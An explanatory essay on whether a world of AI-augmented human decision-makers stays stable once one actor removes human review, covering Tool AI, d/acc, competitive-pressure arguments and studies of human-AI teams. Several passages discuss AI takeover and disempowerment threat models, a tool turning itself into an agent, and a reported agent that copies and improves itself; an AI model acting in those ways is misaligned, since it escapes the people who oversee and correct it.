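# Can a balance among AI-augmented humans survive one actor that switches to autonomous AI?

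## Augmentation, autonomy and the idea of a balanced world

Augmentation means using artificial intelligence while a person still makes or approves the decisions that matter. For example, a doctor might read an AI's list of possible diagnoses and then choose the treatment. Autonomous AI chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Several writers on AI policy hope for what can be called a balanced augmentation world, in which many firms, states and private people hold comparable AI tools, people make the decisions, and no actor can dominate the rest. Critics object that such a world could not last, because an actor that removed its people from decisions would gain speed and scale, and the others would have to copy it or lose. Judging that objection requires knowing what it means to remove people from a decision and what kind of world the hopeful writers have in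 mind.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers. The software reads each invoice, compares it with the order and prepares a bank transfer. If a clerk has to approve the transfer before it is sent, the clerk is in the loop. If the software sends the transfer itself while the clerk watches outgoing payments and can halt any of them before the bank completes it, the clerk is on the loop. If the software sends the transfer and only records it in a log that an auditor reads at the end of the quarter, people are out of the loop. The auditor may spot a mistake and the company may get its money back, but nobody had a chance to prevent the payment.

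The difference is largely timing. The auditor may have more authority than the clerk, but the auditor's objection comes too late to help. A change in timing can therefore take a person out of the loop without changing anyone's job description. If payments that used to clear overnight now clear in two seconds, the clerk watching them on a screen no longer has time to stop them.

Only the arrangement with the approval button counts as augmentation for that payment. When the clerk is on the loop, the software is already autonomous, since it acts unless somebody intervenes. This distinction doesn't depend on how good the clerk's review is, where review means a person's check of what an AI proposes or has done. A clerk who approves two thousand invoices a day is still formally in the loop, even if the review is poor.

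Real organisations mix these arrangements, and autonomy comes in degrees. A firm may let software pay anything under €500 and refer larger payments to a clerk. If it raises the limit to €5,000, and a year later to €50,000, the firm has become far more autonomous, though it would be hard to say when it switched.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision one means. A retailer's directors may decide which countries to sell in while software resets the price of every product every few minutes. People are then in the loop for strategy but not for individual prices. Somebody still chose the software's goal, and perhaps a floor and a ceiling, but the software applies that policy to thousands of cases. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with tools such as a web browser, raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Someone who approves an agent's plan is in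 the loop for the plan but not for the three hundred steps that follow.

Whether a firm counts as augmented therefore depends largely on which decisions are "decisions that matter", and people can reasonably disagree about that. If the retailer and its rivals compete mainly on price, then pricing is arguably the decision that matters, and the firm counts as autonomous even if its board is entirely human.

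### Autonomy is not the same as capability

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's autonomy from its power. Anthony Aguirre, who works with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, describes three separate properties of an AI system, which are autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

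A system can have one of these properties without the others. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, gives examples. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, but not very autonomous or capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable at that one narrow task and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre wants developers to take great care as they approach the combination of all three.

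An actor does not need a better model than its rivals to remove its people. If two firms run identical software but only one has a clerk who approves each payment, they differ in autonomy but not in capability. This bears directly on the instability objection, because an equal distribution of AI tools doesn't guarantee that everyone uses them in the same way.

As of late 2026, AI agents working alone often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wrote that the length of task AI could complete fully autonomously was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, agents in December 2026 would manage tasks about five times as long as in July 2025. Some developers want agents to do more than complete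 long tasks. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) describes an agent, announced by a developer who uses the name Sigil, that could earn money, improve itself and make copies of itself. Task length measures what agents can do unattended, but a company that could leave an agent alone for a day may still choose to check on it every hour.

### AI as a tool, and people who keep up with it

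The hope for AI that assists but does not act is older than today's systems. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, traces the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. He agreed that a general AI agent would be dangerous, but thought that nobody needed to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would be similarly hard to specify and make safe.

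Aguirre's Tool AI can be quite general or quite powerful, provided that it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that people keep what he calls meaningful human control. This means that people must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate the key decisions to it. It also means that the system's makers must guarantee limits on what it can do when it acts on its own. By a guarantee, Aguirre means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a human can always shut the program down. In 2025 he thought such proofs were feasible for short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend them to more complex ones.

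Tool AI in this sense allows some autonomous AI, such as the auction bot. Aguirre rules out handing the important decisions to AI, and he thinks this restriction would sacrifice little. In medicine, for example, existing biologists and chemists would make good use of strong tools. He concedes that cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

Buterin reaches a similar starting point from a different worry. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he considers futures in which superintelligent machines treat people kindly, and finds that people in them tend to end up as something like pets. He prefers tools that extend human thinking. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest themselves, but he would like more programs in which the artist and the machine pass a draft back and forth. He argues that when a person gives feedback at each step, there is less reason to leave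 the high-level planning to the AI, and so less chance that it does something nobody wanted.

Buterin does not think ordinary tools will be enough for long, because people using their hands and a keyboard could not compete with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster. He proposes speeding up people. Brain-computer interfaces might cut the exchange between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and later steps might include changing the brain itself or uploading minds to computers. A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes this as a sequence: AI as tools today, tighter feedback between people and AI tomorrow, and eventually a superintelligence that closely combines the two. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than self-sustaining forms of intelligent life. Sigil's agent was an example of what he opposes, and ForkLog reported that he objected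 to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs.

In the payment example, Aguirre would keep the clerk in the loop by limiting the software, while Buterin would eventually do so by making the clerk faster. Buterin's plan depends on technology that is much further from existing, and he admits that its later stages get weird.

### What would keep the balance

Even if many people have good tools, the strongest of them could still come to rule the rest. Buterin's main protection against this is defence. His approach, d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), is to develop technology quickly while favouring the kinds that protect people over the kinds that help attackers, without giving a central authority more power. He argues that decentralised and democratic societies do well where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, and that a period of conflict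 followed by rule of the strongest is more likely where attack is easy.

*My response to AI 2027* works through the example of engineered pandemics. Buterin supposes that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he estimates is enough to stop even measles from spreading. He presents these figures as guesses. But his argument does not require a perfect defence, because a powerful actor may decide not to attack if the attack has a high chance of at least partly failing.

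All this assumes that nobody gets very far ahead. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor does and no one else roughly keeps up, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. He imagines that a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would have a slightly weaker AI on their side, running on their own device and loyal to them.

Buterin does not rely on diffusion alone. Some people propose that many companies should build many superintelligent AIs so that none grows much stronger than the others, an idea known as polytheistic AI. Buterin doubts that such a balance would hold, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. The network is safer when its operators run several programs, but more than 70 percent of it once depended on a single one, Prysm. That share fell below 45 percent only because people in the Ethereum community deliberately worked to reduce it. According to ForkLog,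 he has since asked that any serious project have a plan for decentralisation as well as one for funding.

Buterin also proposes rules. In *d/acc*, he favours legal liability for those who use AI, and would give international bodies the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. In late 2026 he still supported a mixture of measures. He argued against "Plan C", under which laboratories that care about safety would try to gain a lead over less trusted actors and press for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wanted wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), published a few days later, adds cryptographic checks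 and international oversight to the list.

Aguirre thinks spreading AI tools would be safe only if governments first capped the computing power that goes into AI and made developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm. He doubts that open models would do much to spread power, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate even though free operating systems have existed for decades. Anyone who holds an open model can also remove its safeguards, presumably including any against acting without approval. Aguirre disagrees here with Buterin, who thinks hostility to open models becomes riskier the more one fears a single dominant actor.

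Instead of open release, Keep The Future Human proposes institutions: AI developed by governments under democratic oversight or by nonprofits, public funds that hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Aguirre doesn't expect any of these to appear by default.

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* turned both ideas into scenarios in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviews with researchers and technologists, including Buterin and Aguirre. In the Tool AI scenario, developers scale up controllable and often narrow systems that do not replace human judgement. That world depends on a shared decision about what to build, which in practice probably means rules. The d/acc scenario relies more on diffusion, through bottom-up coordination, privacy-protecting infrastructure, and systems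 designed to survive shocks.

On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Erkers discussed how the two pathways might be combined. This would be useful because a balanced augmentation world needs people to make the decisions and power to be spread among many actors. Tool AI mostly addresses the first need and d/acc the second. With Tool AI alone, a single government could still run everything through human officials and obedient tools, while under d/acc alone a thousand evenly matched companies could each leave everything to autonomous agents.

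None of these writers treats the tool stage as permanent. When the Foresight Institute presented the scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter was surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI. This was because only one of 39 respondents to the commenter's own survey of the forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project replied that most of the experts had seen Tool AI as an interim arrangement that leaves people free to build AGI later, when they are better prepared. Aguirre also allows that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, and Buterin's tools lead to a merger of people and machines. The balance they need would have to last for a limited time, though longer is better. Buterin considers superintelligence less risky if it comes in ten years than in three, and less risky still if it comes in thirty.

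## The argument, premise by premise

The objection that a balance among AI-augmented humans is unstable grew out of an older dispute about whether anyone needs to build AI that acts on its own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit humanity. He thought the charity had neglected a safer option, tool AI.

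### From tool AI to the "obsolescence regime"

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so that even a very capable system could run as a tool. But this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, since its owner only has to replace the step that displays the result with one that carries out the action.

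Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and beat other teams. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching them. So even this early version of tool AI depended on someone being able to stop people who wanted to go beyond tools.

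Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also from 2012, disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. Yudkowsky argued that people mostly notice software that requires their input, but that such software is the exception because human input usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. He also doubted that people could judge what a very capable tool proposed. If it offered a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have to trust that the protein would fold as promised. A reviewer who can't judge a proposal adds delay but little safety, which is one more reason to remove the reviewer.

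The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent, because the AI itself is one of the resources the plan can use. Commenters questioned whether real tools would ever produce such plans. The competitive argument, by contrast, works even if they never do and every AI is perfectly obedient, because the owners make the switch themselves.

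The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave the most detailed version of the competitive argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents beat tools because they are better at acting and become more intelligent.

The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As some steps of a process get faster, the steps that don't will take up a growing share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the software can at most double the speed of those decisions. The relative delay from keeping the person also grows as the software improves. Suppose a job takes the software nine hours and a reviewer one hour. Removing the review shortens the job by a tenth. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, including 60 for review, and removing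 the review would cut it to about a twelfth of that time. The firm could hire more reviewers to handle more jobs at once, but each job would still spend an hour in review.

Gwern also thinks people working with AI eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

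The argument about intelligence is that an AI learns better if it can choose what to study, gather new data and decide how long to think. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. There is also a short proof that, with enough data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always act like a tool by only communicating, and the data lets it learn when acting doesn't help.

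Much of this second case is about how an AI learns rather than who approves its actions afterwards. A Go player could still use AlphaGo only for advice. Likewise, a company might prefer invoice-payment software trained by trial and error, but keep the clerk who approves each payment. The reason to dismiss the clerk comes from the case about acting.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents will specialise. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training on static data, so even an agent would rely mostly on a large model that only makes predictions. His example was GPT-3.5, a 2022 model whose developer, by his account, used 99.9 percent of the computation on the predictor and very little on making it a useful chatbot. This is a good answer to the claim that tools must be less intelligent. But Barak accepts that people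 will build useful agents, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay in the loop. If he is right, defection may even be easier, because anyone who holds a shared model could make it an agent with a small addition. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as further reading, would weaken the argument more if it is right, because Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

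Others on LessWrong extended the comparison into what amounts to a forecast that augmentation will lose. They argued that once developers can build human-level agents, those agents will beat teams of people and tools in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. AI companies are already moving towards agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on AI risk, they do so because it makes business sense and their users want it.

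Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking in AI safety, calls the end point of this process the "obsolescence regime". She means a world in which people who rely on human judgement for important decisions can no longer compete with those who rely on AI. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Cotra described a similar problem inside AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI a growing part in their safety work. If their staff check everything it produces, progress slows down, and if they don't, they give it the power to take over. She sees finding a safe way to rely on its work as a crucial step, one that would let the companies cut back human review without being reckless.

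### Five premises

These writers seldom set out every step. To show that a balanced augmentation world can't last without enforceable limits, the argument needs five claims:

1. Removing people from decisions brings speed, scale or lower cost.
2. In at least one contest that matters the gain is decisive, so that rivals who keep their people cannot hold their position.
3. For at least one actor, errors and liability do not cancel the gain.
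4. Rivals can answer only by removing their own people.
5. Voluntary restraint fails, so only enforceable limits can hold.

Premise 1 is false wherever a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, as in chess before about 2007. It also matters little where something other than human review causes most of the delay. A builder who waits a month for concrete to cure gains almost nothing by saving an hour of review. Comparing the same AI with and without human approval, on work that actors compete over, would test the premise. If the AI did better with human approval today, that still wouldn't show the premise is false for the much stronger AI that Cotra and the LessWrong forecasters have in mind.

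Even a large gain in speed may not be decisive, so premise 2 is separate. An argument can easily assume premise 2, as a model from a LessWrong discussion does. In the model, two teams start with people in charge. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team B can't come out ahead, because adding a condition to a search never improves the best available result. But the condition might reduce Team B's power only slightly, and the survival rule would still eliminate the team. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive, and suggested measuring how much power Team B would lose relative to Team A. Premise 2 fails if that loss stays small, or stops growing, in every contest that determines who holds power.

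The same critic thought that people in team B could leave the pursuit of power to an obedient AI and keep only the final say over how to use the resources. They might lose very little by doing this, but it is doubtful whether a team that lets AI run its whole strategy still counts as augmented humans.

Premise 3 would fail if every actor capable of removing its people expected to lose more from errors, lawsuits or disasters than it would gain. Gwern concedes that regulation, rare but terrible outcomes and correlated failures, such as someone hacking an entire drone fleet, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. The premise is hard to refute because it requires only one actor to expect a net gain. If each of ten actors independently has a 5 percent chance of concluding that it would gain from defecting, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent.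 With a hundred actors, it is more than 99 percent. Spreading AI widely therefore increases the number of actors who might try. The actor most likely to try is the one that most underestimates the danger, so a defection could result from a mistaken belief and then fail.

According to premise 4, rivals have no alternative to copying the defector. They might instead improve their defences, refuse to deal with the defector, pool their resources, or automate one narrow defensive task while people keep the larger decisions. Evidence that any of these works in the contests covered by premise 2 would refute premise 4. Arguments about arms races often omit these options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that a country's failure to adopt superior AI systems may look irresponsible from a national security perspective. But a country could adopt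 better AI and still require an officer's approval. The paper addresses this possibility by also claiming that military operations will become too opaque and complex for meaningful human oversight.

Premise 5 concerns restraint, which means keeping people in decisions even though removing them would bring a private gain. Cases where competitors did this for a long time without being forced to would count against the premise, but only if removing people would have benefited them, since keeping a profitable reviewer takes no restraint. Formal games can show which payoffs would allow restraint to last. The premise also leaves open whether anyone can enforce limits on autonomy. If nobody can, the hopeful writers' case is weaker than the argument claims.

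### Ten firms and four outcomes

Suppose ten freight brokers each have a tenth of a market and use the same AI. For every shipment, the AI selects a haulier and a price, and a reviewer approves the offer before it goes to the customer. Review takes 20 minutes and costs €5 per shipment. One broker then dismisses its reviewers. Its AI is no better than the others', but its offers now go out within seconds and it saves €5 per shipment. It also sends out the mistakes its reviewers would have caught. If they caught one serious mistake per thousand shipments, dismissing them saves money as long as such a mistake costs less than €5,000 on average, even before counting any business won through speed.

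This defection could end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the ten brokers | Is power still balanced? | Do people still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector fails | Its mistakes cost more than it saves, or its gain is too small to threaten the others | Yes | Yes, in at least nine firms |
| Somebody stops the defector | A regulator, an insurer or the AI's supplier makes it bring its reviewers back | Yes | Yes |
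| The others copy the defector | All ten dismiss their reviewers, and each keeps about a tenth of the market | Yes | No |
| The defector dominates | It takes most of the market before the others can respond | No | Only in firms that have lost their influence |

The five premises lead more naturally to the other nine brokers copying the first than to the first dominating them. The nine already have the same AI and could dismiss their own reviewers within days. Competition would then probably force all the brokers to pass most of the savings on to customers, so each would have no reviewers and roughly the same profit as before.

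Domination also needs a premise about timing. The defector's breakout time, the time from its defection until its gain becomes irreversible, has to be shorter than the time its rivals need to respond. A few days of cheaper freight would hardly be enough. The early gain would have to produce further gains, for example by paying for computing power that the others then couldn't buy, or by tying customers to long contracts. In a war, the defector might destroy the forces that its rivals would have automated.

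Many versions of the argument do not keep these two outcomes separate. Gwern calls reliance on tool AIs a "highly unstable equilibrium" because users of agents can outcompete users of tools. That could mean that everyone switches to agents, or that those who switch late go out of business. The LessWrong forecast lists control of the future among the prizes that agents will win, which sounds like domination. Yet a hundred organisations run by agents could beat every human team without any of them dominating the rest. The person who proposed the two-team model predicted that team A would survive but that its people would no longer be in power. The prediction that team A survives is about domination, but its people could lose power just as easily if team B copied team A and both survived.

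*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that companies will face pressure to replace people with AI. People may then become dependent on the owners of AI systems, who would hold too much power, or they may come to rely completely on the AIs themselves, in which case perhaps nobody would hold enough. The Gradual Disempowerment paper argues that the second result can happen even if no actor defects. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi welcomed the paper as a formal account of the problem.

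Both outcomes can also happen at once, at different levels. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI loyal to a single person could replace them. Competitive pressure may push cautious militaries to replace soldiers with AI. If every country automated its army out of fear of the others, the balance between countries might survive while one person came to dominate one of them.

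Domination and the loss of human decisions call for different remedies. Wide access to AI protects the nine brokers against domination by helping them catch up with the defector. It doesn't help them keep their reviewers, who go sooner if the brokers can copy each other faster. Buterin's wish to spread AI capabilities therefore mainly addresses domination, while Aguirre's limits on autonomy address the loss of human decisions. But if only nine of the ten brokers obeyed a limit, it would delay their response and make it easier for the tenth to dominate.

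## What an actor gains by removing its people

An actor that takes people out of its decisions may gain by acting without waiting for approval, running more copies of the AI at once, working through nights and weekends, and saving wages. It also avoids the mistakes people make when they overrule an AI that was right. Removing people saves time and money almost everywhere, though often less than it first seems. Whether the actor also gets better results depends on how good its reviewers are compared with the AI.

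### Delay, scale and cost

Suppose an AI needs one minute to prepare an action and a person needs ten minutes to review it. Removing the review cuts the step from 11 minutes to one, making it 11 times faster. But an organisation that reviews only 5 percent of its actions already averages 1.5 minutes per action, so removing review would make it only 1.5 times faster. The gain also shrinks if the step is part of a longer process. If the whole cycle takes 110 minutes, including the 11 for the AI and the reviewer, removing review shortens it to 100 minutes, which makes the organisation just 10 percent faster. Gwern used Amdahl's law to argue against human overseers, but the law also limits the gain from removing them.

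These figures apply when a reviewer is free as soon as the AI finishes. A single reviewer might instead be busy 90 percent of the time. If actions arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length around an average of ten minutes, the standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 90 minutes before a review starts. Dropping review would make the step about a hundred times faster. But hiring a second reviewer would cut the average wait to under three minutes, though each reviewer would be idle more than half the time. So a rival that wants to keep its people can remove most of this delay by hiring more reviewers.

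The same is true of office hours. A reviewer who works nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If the AI finishes actions at an even rate all week, the average action waits about 15 hours for the office to open. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes a little over four full-time people.

For some work, a cheaper solution is to let the AI run all night and review everything at the end. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a test of this at Google. The company's model worked unattended for 11 hours on about 205,000 lines of code, looking for ways to make the software faster. People then reviewed its proposals, released two and rejected four. The software now prepares long sessions in about 40 percent less time. Google had the AI work overnight without giving up human review, but this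 only works if nothing has to take effect before the reviewers arrive.

Human review is harder to pay for at scale. One copy of the AI produces 60 actions an hour and one person can review six, so each copy needs ten reviewers. A thousand copies would need 10,000 reviewers, who would cost €300,000 an hour at €30 each, and there may not be that many qualified people. Reviewing only 5 percent of the actions would take 500 people and cost €15,000 an hour. An actor that reviews selectively therefore gains much less by removing its people than one that reviews everything, provided it can tell which actions need a person. If the AI makes that choice, reviewers will see the actions it marks as doubtful and miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

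### Does the reviewer make the result better?

Saving €5 on a review is a bad bargain if the reviewer was catching expensive mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons. To pool results in different units, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

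On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than either alone where participants created something open-ended (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 comparisons and could be chance.

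One study in the collection tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people with the AI 69 percent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent. Removing the person would therefore cut mistakes on the hotel task from 31 to 27 in a hundred, on top of any time saved, but would nearly triple them on the bird task, from 10 to 27. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

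Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a newer version that covers only generative AI and updates itself. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall is less certain than the improvement, because only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to g = −0.20.

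The average of −0.35 does not measure how much an actor gains by removing its people. In some of the experiments the person outperformed the AI, so removing the person would have made the results worse. The measures include completion time as well as accuracy, so part of the loss may reflect slowness rather than bad judgement. The average is also a poor guide for any particular hospital or law firm, because the papers cover fields as different as education, software engineering and clinical medicine, and their results vary greatly.

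The estimate may need adjusting in both directions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experienced professionals may work better with AI than the average participant did. But they included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments must have tested models well behind those of late 2026. With stronger models, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

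The project is itself an example of work done with very little review. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. One person spending ten minutes on each screening decision would have needed more than a year of full-time work to review them all. Instead, the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI model from a different developer check 30 more. That model agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions about full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. The researchers call their own audits a sanity check and want larger, independent ones, but they evidently considered a few days of review enough to publish.

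A person can also be in the loop and add almost nothing. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, observed 244 consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to recommend one of several brands and write a memo to the chief executive. About 14 percent used the AI only for selected parts of the task, and they chose the right brand most often. Another 60 percent worked with the AI throughout, questioning and refining its output, but they sometimes accepted wrong answers from it. The remaining 27 percent handed over the whole task and accepted the output with few or no changes, and their memos were less persuasive than everyone else's.

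The last group's results come close to showing what GPT-4 would have done alone, and the more active consultants did better. But the consultants chose how to work, so those who kept control may simply have been better at the job, which would make their results weaker evidence for the value of control. A firm whose consultants all worked like the last group would lose little by dismissing them, since they hardly do the review they are paid for.

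### Cyborg periods

If people help when they are better than the AI and hurt when they are worse, each field should pass through a time when the combination is best. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls this a cyborg period. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on his ideas, divides a field's development into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and together they outperform either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution ranges from negligible to negative.

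Different fields go through these stages at different times. In 2023 the post put high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. Some fields might pass through the middle stage very quickly or skip it, and others might never leave it. Kulveit thinks even short cyborg periods could be pivotal, because people working with AI will be more powerful than people have been before and can still change what happens next. In the balanced augmentation world, keeping people in decisions requires the least restraint during the cyborg period, because an actor that removes them gains speed but loses quality.

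Chess is the usual example of a cyborg period that ended, and Gwern dates the decline of the human contribution to about 2007. But commenters on *Cyborg Periods* disagreed about whether people have become useless in chess. One cited an online discussion suggesting that teams of a person and a program still beat programs alone. Another thought the discussion's evidence was weak because it relied partly on a 2016 interview and on ratings that are hard to compare. Programs usually earn their ratings in tournaments where they all run on equally powerful hardware, while a person working with a program can use any hardware.

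A person can make a human-program chess team worse than the program alone by overruling it at the wrong moment. One commenter argued that this can't happen, because the person could always just play the program's move, but that is true only of a person who knows when to do so. The argument is strongest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, so the time spent thinking matters little. In a five-minute game, the person uses up time even when their advice is good. High-level correspondence games also mostly end in draws, which suggests that play is close to perfect and a person can do little to improve it.

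The commenter who doubted the evidence thought extra hardware could now replace whatever a person adds. If so, the cyborg period in chess is over in practice, even if a careful person still occasionally finds a better move.

### What ends a cyborg period

As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from improving its answers to making them worse. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 percent of its correct answers. When the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes 5 answers in every hundred and spoils 1.8. When the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes 0.5 and spoils almost 2. In general, review improves accuracy only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its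 correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The reviewer in this example stops being useful when the AI's error rate falls below about 4 percent.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an AI's mistake is ten times as bad as overruling a correct answer, the reviewer is worth listening to until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.4 percent. The reviewer could also improve, for example by overruling the AI only when the evidence is overwhelming, but this gets harder as the AI gets better. A comment on *Cyborg Periods* points out that if a person's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 percent of cases, it may be very hard to recognise the other 0.1 percent.

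The same comment proposes a test based on the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse. By this test, a cyborg period can end while people are still slightly helpful, because the same money would buy more improvement if spent on computing power. A €5 human review, for example, is worth buying only if it improves the result more than other uses of €5, such as having the AI attempt the task several more times and compare the answers.

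Dividing the work differently might make the period last longer. In most of the experiments from before mid-2023, the AI advised on the whole decision and a person made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. In the newer collection, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work. They did not design this comparison to show cause and effect, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

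A division of labour keeps people useful, but not necessarily in charge. A lawyer who interviews the client while an AI decides on the legal strategy does valuable work but doesn't make the decision that matters. It is also possible for people to stay in charge while doing little of the work. The comment with the $1,000 test notes that even a well-aligned AI, one that does what people want, would still need them to say what they want, and leaves open whether this belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period. People who only state their preferences might slow the actor down very little. But it is unclear whether they are still making the decisions, as it was in the two-team model, where people keep the final say over resources and leave the rest to AI.

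### The evidence from Google

Software is a good place to look for the end of a cyborg period, because AI agents are good at it and companies can measure the agents' output. At Google DeepMind, the period did not seem to be over in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development while people remained involved, and that the process as a whole had not sped up significantly.

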